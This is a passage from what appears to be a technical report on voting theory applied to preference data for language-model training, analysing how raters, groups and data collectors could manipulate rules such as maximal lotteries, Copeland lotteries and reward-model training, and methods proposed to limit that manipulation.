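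Suppose that rater 4's true ranking is c, d, a, b and everyone else votes as in Q. Then a is the Condorcet winner, so the rater gets a by being honest. By reporting c, d, b, a, the rater can produce Q instead. If this lie is not to pay, the lottery in Q must give b, the only response the rater likes less than a, at least as much probability as c and d together. Writing p for the probabilities in the profile concerned, this means p(c) + p(d) ≤ p(b). Sometimes the argument runs the other way, because a rater in P or Q could lie to make some response the Condorcet winner. Three such changes are enough for each profile:

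| Profile | Changed ranking | Condorcet winner after the change | Condition on the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | rater 4: c, d, a, b | a | p(c) + p(d) ≤ p(b) |
| Q | rater 3: a, b, c, d | b | p(a) ≤ p(c) + p(d) |
| Q | rater 3: d, a, c, b | d | p(b) + p(c) ≤ p(a) |
| P | rater 4: c, d, a, b | a | p(c) + p(d) ≤ p(b) |
| P | rater 2: b, c, d, a | c | p(b) ≤ p(a) + p(d) |
| P | rater 5: b, c, a, d | b | p(a) + p(d) ≤ p(c) |

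For Q, the conditions give p(b) + p(c) ≤ p(a) ≤ p(c) + p(d) ≤ p(b). Since p(b) + p(c) ≤ p(b), p(c) must be zero. All the terms are then equal, so a, b and d each get 1/3. The same reasoning for P gives p(d) = 0 and 1/3 each for a, b and c.

Now let P be the true profile. Rater 2, whose ranking is b, d, a, c, can report d, b, a, c and turn P into Q. This replaces c, the rater's last choice, with d, the second choice, and leaves the chances of a and b unchanged. The rater gains regardless of their utilities, so no rule that satisfies all the conditions is strategyproof.

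The maximal lottery returns these two lotteries, so it satisfies all six conditions and fails at the final step. The Condorcet rule fails earlier. It gives each response probability 1/4 in both profiles, so rater 2 has nothing to gain, but p(c) + p(d) is larger than p(b). A rater with the true ranking c, d, a, b would give up a certain a for a 1/2 chance of c or d and a 1/4 chance of b.

Adding pairs of raters with opposite rankings, who cancel out in every comparison, extends the proof to larger odd pools. The general question is open for even pools, but Brandt and colleagues cover those of ten or more if copying every rater the same number of times never changes the rule's outcome. Any target computed from win rates has this property, because such copying leaves win rates unchanged.

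### Efficient rules and the case of three responses

Giving up Condorcet-consistency does not help much if the rule must still be PC-efficient. A lottery is PC-efficient if no other lottery is, by PC preferences, at least as good for every rater and better for at least one. Brandt and colleagues prove that no PC-efficient rule that treats all raters alike and all responses alike is PC-strategyproof. The theorem applies when there are at least four responses and at least three raters, but the cases of four and six raters remain open. They prove this by showing that such a rule would have to pick any response that more than half of the raters rank first, and that no PC-efficient, PC-strategyproof rule can do so.

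Random dictatorship is strategyproof even in the strong sense, so it must fail PC-efficiency. Suppose three raters rank a, b, c, one ranks b, a, c and one ranks c, a, b. Random dictatorship picks a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each. Picking a with certainty is better for the first three raters. The other two are no worse off in the PC sense, because for each of them the lottery is as likely to pick a response they prefer to a as one they like less.

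Neither theorem applies to the Condorcet rule when there are three responses and no ties. Ranking honestly already gives a rater's favourite the most help and their last choice the least, so a lie can only replace a certain second choice with the equal lottery, or the reverse. In PC terms the two are equally good, as they were for the x, a, y rater. Richard Potthoff proposed this rule in 1970 to prevent manipulation, and Brandt and colleagues extend it to tied votes. With four responses the rule is no longer strategyproof, because the equal lottery is better than a certain third choice half the time and worse only a quarter of the time.

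### Ruling out some raters or some profiles

All these standards cover many possible utility functions, but a developer may know more about the raters' utilities. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, therefore requires only that raters with certain utilities have no reason to lie. With three responses, the Condorcet rule meets this requirement if every rater's second choice is worth exactly the average of the other two. With four or more, no Condorcet-consistent rule meets it, even if all raters have the same known pattern of utilities, such as 10, 6, 3 and 0 from first choice to last.

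Rules that rely on raters' favourites do better. One such rule picks a response with certainty if all but at most k raters rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. Raters have no reason to lie if the gap in utility between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last. With k = 10, and utilities of 1 for the favourite and 0 for the last choice, the second choice must be worth no more than 1/11. Lederer also proves a limit when raters are nearly indifferent between their top two choices. If the gap between those two is at most 1% of the gap between the second and third, no efficient and strategyproof rule can guarantee more than a 92% chance to a response that 90% of raters rank first. This limit is likely to matter for model responses, because a rater's top two will often be two wordings of the same good answer.

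Picking the Condorcet winner is strategyproof when every possible profile has one. For such profiles and an odd number of raters, Brandt and colleagues (2023) show that the only strongly strategyproof rules that can pick every response with certainty are the Condorcet rule, random dictatorships, and mixtures of the two. If the rule must also handle further profiles, and raters can reach all of them through suitable sequences of swaps between neighbouring responses, only random dictatorships remain. Making cycles rare is therefore not enough to make the Condorcet rule strategyproof. Prompts on which raters care about a single dimension, such as length, are an exception, because this restricts each ranking separately.

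Some rules that are weakly but not strongly strategyproof come close to a majority target. A response's Copeland score is the number of pairwise contests it wins, with half a point for a tie. Brandt and Lederer prove that a rule is weakly strategyproof if it picks each response with probability proportional to a fixed positive power of this score. With ten responses and no cycles, the scores run from 9 down to 0, and the rule picks the winner 20% of the time if it uses the scores themselves and 71% of the time if it uses their tenth powers.

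These rules still give some probability to responses that every rater likes less than another response. Brandt and Lederer prove that with five or more responses, no weakly strategyproof rule can avoid this if it uses only majority margins and treats all responses alike. They conjecture that no weakly strategyproof rule of any kind is both efficient and Condorcet-consistent. If raters may be indifferent, an earlier theorem they cite shows that no Condorcet-consistent rule is even weakly strategyproof. This matters for language models because raters often have no preference between two responses.

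### The price in numbers

A strongly strategyproof rule can favour Condorcet winners only slightly. Brandt and colleagues prove in their paper on relaxed consistency that, with m responses and at least three raters, no such rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability of being chosen above 2/m. The guarantee is at most 20% for ten responses and 0.2% for a thousand.

The Copeland lottery, which selects each response with probability proportional to its Copeland score, reaches this limit. It is equivalent to drawing two responses at random and returning the one that a majority prefers. A rater's vote on a pair matters only if that pair is drawn, and then an honest vote is best. A Condorcet winner wins whenever it is drawn, which happens with probability 2/m.

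To see why nothing does better, it is enough to look at rules that treat all raters alike and all responses alike, since averaging any rule over all relabellings preserves both strategyproofness and the guarantee. Salvador Barberà proved in 1979 that every strongly strategyproof rule of this type mixes two methods:

- **Pairwise support.** Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs gets an equal share of the total probability, which the rule divides by the number of raters on each side. A Condorcet winner belongs to m − 1 pairs, and together they hold 2/m.
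- **Points for positions.** Each rater gives a response a fixed amount of probability for its place in their ranking. In some profiles, at least half of the responses could each become the Condorcet winner if raters reordered only the others. Such a reordering does not change the response's own points, so it must already have the guaranteed probability, and half of the responses cannot each have more than 2/m.

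The bound matters when training only approximates a majority target. A penalty that keeps the model close to its reference policy prevents a Condorcet winner from reaching probability 1, so the theorems about Condorcet-consistent rules do not apply directly. But if the trained model gives a Condorcet winner probability above 2/m whenever one exists, some rater can gain by lying in the strong sense.

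The Copeland lottery is also inefficient. If all raters rank x first and y second among ten responses, x gets 20% and y still gets 17.8%. Brandt and colleagues show that this is the best possible ratio for a strongly strategyproof rule with at least four responses and five raters, and that the higher the guarantee for Condorcet winners, the more probability the rule must sometimes give to a response that everyone ranks below another.

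Duplicates worsen the problem because m includes every copy. The Copeland lottery always picks the winning response when it faces a single rival. If it instead faces nine clones of that rival, the winner's probability of being picked falls to 0.2, because 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain two clones and no winner. Whoever supplies the responses can therefore make a majority winner lose most of the time without changing any votes.

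### Why win rates cannot give a random dictatorship

Random dictatorship is the only anonymous rule that is both efficient and strongly strategyproof, but a developer cannot compute it from pairwise win rates. If half of the raters rank a, b, c and half rank c, b, a, every win rate is 50%. The same is true if half rank b, a, c and half rank c, a, b. Random dictatorship picks a or c with equal probability in the first population and b or c with equal probability in the second, but a method that uses only win rates must treat both populations the same way.

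Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, prove the general point with populations that are not evenly split. In one, a third of raters rank a > b > c, a third rank b > a > c and a third rank c > a > b. In the other, two thirds rank a > b > c and one third rank c > b > a. In both populations, a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each with a win rate of two thirds, but b is the first choice of a third of raters in the first population and of none in the second.

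Together with Gibbard's theorem, this means that no rule computed from pairwise win rates is both efficient and strongly strategyproof when there are three or more responses. Collecting more comparisons would not help, because even perfectly known win rates lack the necessary information.

Methods based on win rates cannot even approximate random dictatorship well in every case. Kim and colleagues consider a population in which all win rates are 50%, so a method has no basis for favouring any response. But one response may be the favourite of half the raters and the last choice of the other half. With ten responses, an equal lottery gives it a 10% chance, which is a fifth of its supporters' share of the population. Kim and colleagues show that no method based on win rates can guarantee every group of supporters a higher fraction of its share, and they propose a rule that tries to come as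 close to random dictatorship as the data allow.

Random dictatorship depends on raters' favourite responses, which a comparison of two responses doesn't identify when the list is longer. A developer can collect the favourites by showing each rater the whole list and asking for one. Raters then have to read every response on the list instead of two, and the result covers only those responses.

### Honesty, majorities and clones compared

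The table compares the three rules by the strong standard of strategyproofness and applies them to the running example.

| | Random dictatorship | Copeland lottery | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rater gain by lying? | no | no | yes |
| Lowest possible chance of a Condorcet winner | 0 | 2/m | 1 |
| Highest possible chance of a response that everyone ranks below another | 0 | 2(m − 2)/(m(m − 1)) | 0 |
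| Can win rates alone determine it? | no | yes | yes |
| Chances of a, b and c in the running example | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 1/3 each | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| Total chance of b if the list has nine exact clones of it | 2/5 | 9/11 | 1/5 |

Random dictatorship may never choose the Condorcet winner, because that response can be a compromise that is nobody's favourite. It also follows eccentric raters in proportion to their number, so if 99 of 100 raters share a favourite, the model still gives the other rater's favourite one time in a hundred.

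Under random dictatorship, exact clones divide their supporters without changing the total number. The split depends only on the raters who rank one of the clones first. Composition-consistency is stricter, as it requires the split to also reflect the other raters' preferences among the clones. Brandl and Brandt note that maximal lotteries satisfy this requirement.

Strategyproofness protects against groups of like-minded raters as well as individuals. Lederer proves that if no individual with a given true ranking and utility function can gain by lying, no group of such raters can gain by lying together, however large it is. Protection against a single rater in a large pool does not seem enough to justify strong strategyproofness. In the running example with 1,000 raters, the most profitable lie gains 0.2 percentage points, while a Copeland lottery over ten responses fails to choose a Condorcet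 winner 80% of the time.

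## How much a group of raters can take, and methods that limit it

A single rater in a large pool can rarely overturn a majority, but a coordinated group often can. Suppose response x beats y with a win rate of 1/2 + d, and a share g of all raters prefer x but agree to vote for y. The win rate of x then falls to 1/2 + d − g, so y wins whenever g is larger than d. If x would win 55% to 45%, then d = 0.05, and the group needs just over 5% of the pool to reverse the result, or 51 raters out of 1,000. Raters who already prefer y can't lower x's win rate further, because they vote against x anyway.

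### What a group gains by reversing a majority

Raters who prefer x to y have a reason to vote for y only if doing so helps some third response. Suppose that of 1,200 raters, 460 like x best, 340 like y best and 400 like z best, and that each group splits evenly on which of the other two responses it prefers. Then x beats y by 660 votes to 540, which is 55%. It also beats z by 630 to 570, and z beats y by the same score. Response x is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery picks it with certainty.

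Half of z's supporters, 200 raters, rank the responses z, x, y. If more than 60 of them falsely claim to prefer y to x, the majority preferences form a cycle. When f raters do this, with f above 60, z gets probability 1 − 60/f, and x and y share the rest equally.

| Raters who lie | Chance of x | Chance of y | Chance of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 61 | 49.2% | 49.2% | 1.6% |
| 120 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
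| 200 | 15% | 15% | 70% |

A group that barely crosses the threshold harms itself, because it gives almost half of the probability to its own last choice. If all 200 lie, they raise their favourite's probability from zero to 70%, and they gain as long as x is worth less than about 82% as much to them as z (counting y as zero). A group therefore starts to have an effect at the threshold, but to gain from lying it needs to be considerably larger, and its members need a fair idea of the margins.

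Brandl and colleagues proved that no single rater can benefit by lying to displace a Condorcet winner, but their proof doesn't cover raters who lie as a group. Here the group does benefit, since the new lottery is better than x for the liars 70% of the time and worse only 15% of the time.

The example adapts one by Kim and colleagues, who let the lead of x's supporters shrink towards zero. The probability of z then approaches 1, although only a third of the raters like it best. A group of a given size can take more when the honest contest is closer.

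Majorities in real preference data can be narrow. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from such data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. As far as anyone knows, those raters were careless or had no settled opinion, and the data are harm ratings rather than pairwise comparisons. But if including some unreliable raters changes nearly a fifth of the verdicts, a coordinated group of similar size could presumably change many of them too.

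### Holding each group to its share

A majority that shares one favourite can decide the outcome without lying. If 501 of 1,000 raters rank x first, x beats every other response by at least two votes, so a Condorcet-consistent rule always picks x, whatever the other 499 prefer. Kim and colleagues start from a near-tie like this between two responses, where reward-model training and NLHF both produce the majority's favourite every time. They object to treating two nearly equal groups so unequally and to the sudden switch in output when the majority changes.

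They propose two requirements instead. A group here means all raters who share a favourite, and w is its share of the population.

- **Population-proportional alignment.** The probability of each group's favourite must be at least α × w, where α is above zero. It may vary with the population, and α = 1 means exact proportionality.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** Whatever rankings a group reports, its favourite must get a probability of at most γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. A group can then force its favourite through with certainty only if it is the entire population.

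The maximal lottery fails the proportionality requirement badly. Suppose each of ten responses is the favourite of about a tenth of the raters, with one slightly above a tenth and another slightly below, and every rater is indifferent among the other nine. The maximal lottery gives probability 1 to the response with slightly more than a tenth. Reward-model training gives the same result, because that response also has the highest average win rate.

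Both methods fail the manipulability requirement too. For reward models, Kim and colleagues use a population in which 30% rank the responses x, y, z, 45% rank them y, x, z, and 25% rank them z, x, y. The Borda rule, which reward models approximate, picks x. If the 45% group moves x to the bottom of its reported ranking, the rule picks y with certainty. The same lie is less effective against a maximal lottery. It creates a cycle and raises the probability of y from 0 to 40%, while x gets 50% and z gets 10%.

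The limit on manipulation applies to honest reports as well as false ones. The 501 raters above violate it by voting sincerely, so every Condorcet-consistent rule fails even when nobody lies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement differs from strategyproofness. It only limits how over-represented a group can become and doesn't address each rater's incentive to misreport.

### Estimating group shares from win rates

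Random dictatorship would meet both requirements perfectly, but win rates do not reveal how many raters like each response best. They do set a ceiling. Everyone whose favourite is x votes for x in every comparison, so x's supporters cannot outnumber the votes it gets in its worst one. Let u(x) be the lowest win rate of x against any other response. Then w(x) is at most u(x). Kim and colleagues give each response a probability proportional to this ceiling:

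π(x) = u(x) / (sum of u over all responses).

In the five-rater running example, the lowest win rates are 2/5 for a, 2/5 for b and 1/5 for c. They add up to 1, so they must equal the true shares, and the rule reproduces random dictatorship exactly. Usually the sum is larger. In the two earlier populations with the same win rates but different favourites, the lowest win rates are 2/3 for a and 1/3 each for b and c, so the rule gives 1/2 to a and 1/4 each to b and c. In both populations, every group gets at least three quarters of its share.

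That figure, 3/4 here, is one divided by the sum of the ceilings, and it is guaranteed for any population. A developer can compute it from the win rates alone and see how far the result might be from proportional. If ten responses all tie with one another, the figure drops to 1/5.

Unlike the maximal lottery, the rule is monotonic, so raters who care only about their favourite always do best to name it truthfully. They can still gain by lying about the rest of the ranking, because lowering a rival's lowest win rate reduces its probability. This gain is limited because a rival keeps the votes of its own supporters. Kim and colleagues use this to show that a group with share w can never push its favourite's probability above u/(u + 1 − w), where u is the most the favourite can get of the vote in its worst comparison. This bound is at most (1 + w)/2. The looser bound is weak for small groups,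 as it allows a 10% group to reach 55%. If that group's favourite never gets more than 30% of the vote in its worst comparison, the tighter bound is 25%.

In the example with 1,200 raters, the rule gives x 36.2%, y 31.0% and z 32.8% when everyone is honest. If the 200 raters lie, z rises to 35.6%, whereas under the maximal lottery it rises from 0 to 70%. Their last choice, y, also rises to 35.6%, so they gain only if they value x less than about 38% as much as z.

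Under this rule, duplicating a response can increase its total probability. Suppose someone adds an exact clone of b to the running example, and the raters prefer the original to the clone by three votes to two. Both have a lowest win rate of 2/5, and together they get 57% of the probability, up from 40% for b alone. A developer who adopts the rule to limit groups of raters therefore gives more power to whoever supplies the responses.

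### Trading proportionality for majority winners

No rule can satisfy both proportionality and Condorcet-consistency. With two responses and a 51% majority, one requires some probability for the losing response and the other requires none. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, β, that moves the result from one towards the other:

π(x) is proportional to u(x) × exp(β × u(x)).

At β = 0 this is the rule above. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the response whose worst result is best, which is the one the minimax voting rule picks. If there is a Condorcet winner, minimax picks it, because it gets more than half the votes in every comparison and each of its rivals gets less than half in at least one. With ten responses and a Condorcet winner whose closest contest is 55% to 45%, a β of 42 is enough to give the winner at least 90% of the probability.

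The method was tested on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. Each of 50 runs drew 100,000 comparisons. The test measured how often raters would prefer the resulting choice to a film picked at random, the lowest ratio of probability to population share for any group, and a single group's average gain from manipulating.

| | Win rate over a random film | Lowest ratio of probability to share |
|---|---|---|
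| Reward-model training | 77.8% | 0 |
| NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional rule, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional rule, very high β | 77.8% | 0 |

The average gain from manipulation was 6.1 percentage points for reward-model training, 1.2 for NLHF and less than 0.1 for the paper's method at β = 1. The paper's method was therefore harder to manipulate, but even NLHF's 1.2 points were far below the near-certainty in the worst-case example. For film preferences of this kind, at least, groups that shared a favourite had little to gain from lying to a majority-based rule. Proportionality also reduced the advantage over a random choice, to only about a third of NLHF's at β = 0.

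The language-model experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. In one, the model answered questions about its favourite colour, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated raters. The win rate over the untrained model rose from 61.6% at β = 0 to 84.3% at β = 1, while the lowest ratio fell from 0.088 to 0.0003. Direct preference optimisation reached 85.7% with a ratio of 0.

Another experiment used 52,000 general prompts and two simulated groups of raters, with shares of 80% and 20%. The groups preferred different levels of expertise in one version and different levels of friendliness in the other. With only two kinds of answer, the rule should in theory reproduce the shares exactly, which would give a ratio of 1. The trained models reached 0.14 for expertise and 0.50 for friendliness, compared with 0.13 and 0.38 for direct preference optimisation. Kim and colleagues attribute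 part of the weak effect to noise, because another language model classified each answer. They did not compare either version with NLHF, which cannot learn from a fixed dataset. The manipulation figures come only from the film data.

### The case for following the majority

A defender of majority rule can reply that this behaviour is the purpose of the rule. If 55% of people prefer one of two answers, giving it every time satisfies 55% of them. Giving each answer in proportion to its support satisfies an average of 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. With an 80% majority, the figures are 80% and 68%. Proportionality satisfies fewer people on average whenever one of two answers has a majority short of unanimity, and the gap is largest when that majority is 75%.

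Halpern and colleagues consider how much average utility a method can lose in the worst case when it sees only anonymous comparisons. They describe the maximal lottery as optimal on that measure in a precise sense, making the most of the information in pairwise votes.

Whether a model should follow the majority or answer in proportion to its raters' views seems to depend on the prompt. If a fifth of raters believe a wrong dose of a medicine is correct, a proportional model would recommend it to one user in five. For a request to write a poem or name a good film, the same variety is harmless and probably welcome. Either approach can be defended on a contested political question, since a model that always sides with 51% of its raters presents a near-tie as settled. Coordinated lying remains a problem, because a defender wants the model to follow the honest majority, and in the example with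 1,200 raters, a sixth of them took most of the probability away from that majority's answer.

### When raters can exaggerate

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study a different target, the response with the highest average reward across raters. In their model, each response has known features, and each rater gives every feature a weight. The rater's reward for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The training method estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which raters choose more consistently when their preference is stronger.

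Because the method adds up strengths of preference, raters can gain by exaggerating. Suppose two raters judge two responses by detail and warmth. Response a scores 1/2 on both, and response b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, so a has a total reward of 1 and b has 3/4. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the reported total for a falls to 1/2 while b's stays at 3/4, so the method picks b. The first rater's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie works against a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

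One rater can also make the result much worse for everyone else. In the paper's construction, every rater but one mildly likes response a. Response b gives the remaining rater a tiny benefit and is full of some feature that nobody cares about, such as elaborate formatting. That rater claims to care about formatting as strongly as the method allows, which outweighs all the mild preferences for a. The method switches to b, and average reward falls almost to zero. With three or more raters, a majority vote between the two responses would prevent this, because each vote counts once however strongly the rater claims to feel.

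### The price of ruling out lies completely

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, or 1% with 100 raters.

For methods that always return the same policy for the same data, the proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The appendix extends the proof to randomised policies using Gibbard's theorem on lotteries, but it states that theorem too narrowly. In the appendix's version, every strategyproof rule is a mixture of rules that pick one rater's favourite and rules limited to two responses. Another strategyproof rule draws a rater at random and picks that rater's first or second choice with equal probability, and it does much better than 1/k in the paper's example.

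The limit still holds for randomised policies. Suppose k raters each care about a different response and get nothing from any other. At least one of those responses must have a probability of 1/k or less. Now suppose its supporter cares a thousand times more, while the other raters' preferences stay the same. The supporter still wants only to make that response as likely as possible. If reporting the stronger preference raised its probability, the supporter would have gained by exaggerating in the original case, so a strategyproof method must keep the probability at 1/k or less. Nearly all of the available reward now depends on that response, so as the supporter's preference grows, the method's share of the best possible reward falls to 1/k or below.

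The argument needs one rater whose stakes are far larger than everyone else's, and real data may contain no such person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, computed the effect of a random dictatorship on real human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. The language-model data came from 2,387 raters, so 1/k would be 0.04%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the best possible welfare in the worst case, but it lost only a limited part in all four datasets. Some raters were still worse off than under a model that chose at random.

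### The pessimistic median

To escape the 1/k limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights separately, with a margin of error around each estimate.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. Since the estimates are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
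3. Choose the policy with the best result under the least favourable medians in that range, which is the pessimistic part.

Using the median instead of the average removes the reward for exaggeration. Suppose five raters give length the weights −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3. Both the average, 0.3, and the median, 0.5, favour longer responses. If the rater at −2 reports −100 instead, the average falls to −19.3, but the median stays at 0.5.

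The median method works only if the policy can adjust every feature independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the achievable feature averages fill a box, so any combination of high and low values is available. The best policy then pushes each feature as high as possible if the median is positive and as low as possible if it is negative, and a rater can change a direction only by voting against their own interest. Real responses don't fit this assumption well, because a text can hardly be both very short and very thorough. When features trade off like this, a rater may gain by lying about one to influence another.

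With d features and n comparisons per rater, the bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

- A rater can gain at most about κ√(d/n) by lying, where κ is larger if that rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies that training could produce.
- The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where the last term also depends on how well the data cover the best policy.

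Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves how much a rater can gain by lying. But because the last term contains the factor k, doubling the number of raters without making that term worse requires four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total. Such numbers are realistic for a few dozen committed raters and a short list of features, but hardly for thousands of occasional raters.

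The √(d/k) term also depends on the proof's assumption that the median weight becomes a better estimate of the average weight as raters join. This is true if opinions are spread symmetrically around the average, but may fail otherwise. If 60% of raters mildly want longer responses, with a weight of 1, and 40% strongly want shorter ones, with a weight of −3, the median is 1 and the average is −0.6. The method makes responses longer, while the policy with the highest average reward would make them shorter, and adding raters does not close the gap. The preprint contains no experiments showing how often this matters.

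This method aims for the highest average reward, so it is not a safer way to reach a majority target. Outside the box assumption, it can reject a Condorcet winner. Suppose three raters value response x at 9, 5 and 1, and response y at 8, 4 and 8, with each response as its own feature. Two of the three prefer x, but y has the higher median, 8 against 5, and the higher average, so the method picks y.

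### Voting on one pair at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues find a more favourable result for majorities in a different decision problem, where each query offers exactly two responses and a rater's total welfare is the sum of their welfare on each query. Any method that settles each query by its own vote is then strategyproof, provided that more support never hurts a response. Simple majority voting and following a randomly chosen rater's preference both meet this condition. These methods are strategyproof because an honest vote is the rater's best vote on every query and doesn't affect the other queries.

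They also show that ordinary reward-model training behaves on average as if it answered each query by sampling a rater, provided the queries in use resemble those in training. If raters always choose the response they prefer, without random error, they have no incentive to lie. This is compatible with the result that one rater can ruin existing methods, because here raters can't express how strongly they prefer a response, and the model picks between two given responses with the learned probabilities. A model that writes its own text chooses among a vast number of responses, and every gain from lying to a majority-based rule in this report depends on a third response. Voting pair by pair is therefore a good fit for a system that selects between two drafts, but much less suitable for the model that writes them.

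### Paying raters to be honest

Payments can also give participants a reason to report honestly. The classic scheme is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, in which each participant's payment depends on how their report affects everyone else. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to pairwise comparisons and applies it to a local electricity market, where a grid operator pays households to shift their consumption. Households find it hard to put a price on doing the laundry at night, but they can say which of two schedules they prefer.

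The operator asks each household K such questions, chosen to be as informative as possible, and estimates its costs from the answers. It then selects the schedule with the lowest total estimated cost and calculates the payments. Each household's payment depends on the other households' estimated costs, so each household does best when the total is as low as possible.

With high probability, a household can gain at most an amount of order d/√K by lying, where d is the number of features that determine its costs. An honest household loses at most the same amount by taking part. The guarantee requires more than d(d + 1)/2 questions per household, so more than 120 for 15 features. Landolt and colleagues tested the scheme in a numerical study of an electricity market, not on language models.

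For a language model, raters would pay the developer. Suppose one rater would pay $10 for the model to give response x, and two others would pay $3 each for y. The mechanism picks x and charges its supporter $6, the value that the other two lose. If x were worth only $4 to that rater, exaggerating could still get x chosen, but the rater would pay $6 for it and so would do better by being honest. To make the job attractive, the developer could first pay every rater a flat fee, which wouldn't change these incentives.

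This assumes that raters can express the value of the outcome in money, which is doubtful for the raters a developer should worry about most. Someone who wants a model to favour a political cause, or a company that wants it to recommend a product, may value the outcome far more than any fee for rating. Under the mechanism, such a rater can report that value honestly and buy the outcome by paying for the loss to the other raters. The payment doesn't cover the loss to the millions of users who never took part.

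VCG payments deter a single rater from lying, but two raters who coordinate can get the outcome they want without paying anything. Suppose two raters value x at $1 each and the other raters value y at $6 in total. If both claim that x is worth $10 to them, x wins. Neither pays, because the other's $10 claim is enough for x to win.

In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) reward raters with influence instead of money. Their platform gives each rater a weight and adjusts it over time according to the rater's accuracy. They prove that raters who want to keep their influence do best by reporting honestly, and that the platform's average loss compared with relying on the most accurate rater shrinks towards zero. The method works because the raters' answers can be checked later. In their main example, raters judge which description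 of current traffic is right, and their answers are checked against road sensor data after a delay.

Most preference data has no such sensor, because nothing that happens later can show, for example, which of two condolence letters was better. A developer could mix in some questions with known answers and weight raters by how accurately they answer them, but a patient manipulator would answer those correctly, gain influence, and use it on the comparisons that nobody can check.

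## Steering the result by choosing which comparisons are made

Voting theory assumes that every rater ranks every response. In the running example, each of the five raters ranks all three responses, so every entry in the table of margins is based on the same five people. Preference data for a language model covers only some of the pairs, with few labels on each. A preference model therefore learns each pair's win rate among the people who judged that pair, and two entries in the same table may come from entirely different people. Someone can change the target by influencing who judges which pairs, even if every answer is truthful.

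### A rater who skips one pair

Either of the two raters who rank the responses b, c, a can make response a less likely by falsely reporting that they prefer c to b, or by skipping that comparison. If one of them skips it and answers the other two comparisons honestly, b beats c by three votes to one instead of four to one.

The effect depends on whether the developer computes the lottery from raw vote margins or from win rates. b's margin over c falls from three votes to two, while its win rate falls from 80% to 75%, a smaller change because the missing vote also drops out of the total.

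| Behaviour on the pair b, c | Chances of a, b, c from raw margins | Chances of a, b, c from win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers honestly | 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| One b, c, a rater skips the pair | 50%, 25%, 25% | 55.6%, 22.2%, 22.2% |
| Both b, c, a raters skip the pair | 33.3% each | 45.5%, 27.3%, 27.3% |
| One b, c, a rater falsely prefers c | 33.3% each | 33.3% each |

Skipping raises both the chance of b and the chance of b or c, so the rater gains regardless of their utilities. With raw margins, two raters who skip a pair have the same effect as one who lies about it. Skipping is also much easier to defend, because a false answer might contradict the rater's other answers, while a rater who skips can always say that they couldn't decide.

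### Staying away from the whole vote

Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015) prove in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* that, under maximal lotteries, a rater with PC preferences never gains by withholding every comparison. They also show that no group can abstain in a way that makes every member better off under stochastic dominance. Hervé Moulin had shown in 1988 that no deterministic Condorcet-consistent rule guarantees that a rater never gains by abstaining.

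To prove this, let p be the maximal lottery when everyone votes and q the maximal lottery without a particular rater. p at least ties with q when everyone votes, and q at least ties with p when the rater is left out. The two counts differ only by that rater's votes, so on balance those votes must favour p or be evenly split.

In the running example, suppose the rater who ranks b first, c second and a last abstains. Among the other four, a beats b and b beats c, each by three votes to one, and a ties with c. Response b then has zero probability, and every mix of a and c that gives a at least half is maximal. By the PC standard, none of these mixes is better for the absent rater than the lottery that results when they vote. But if the tie resolves into an even mix of a and c, abstaining raises expected utility for a rater who values c at more than two thirds of b (counting a as zero).

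The same proof shows why skipping a single pair can benefit a rater. For one answer on b and c, counted in raw margins, the proof guarantees only that giving the answer does not lower b's probability relative to c's. This holds in the example, where b and c are equally likely whether or not the rater answers. But the guarantee doesn't cover the probability of a, and the rater gains from skipping only because that probability falls.

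This leaves little protection in practice. Many raters see only one pair for a given prompt, so for them skipping the pair is the same as not voting. The rest of their ranking is never counted, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover it. Taking part does not always help either, because, as Brandt and colleagues note, one more rater may be unable to change a Condorcet winner.

### Steering through assignments alone

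The person who assigns items to raters has more power than any single rater. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) study a collector who controls only which people judge which items. An organisation fixes how many items each person judges, how many people judge each item and, in some designs, how many come from each demographic group. Everyone answers truthfully, and the training procedure stays the same. The collector knows how people judged earlier items and can read the new items, but must choose the assignment before seeing any new judgments.

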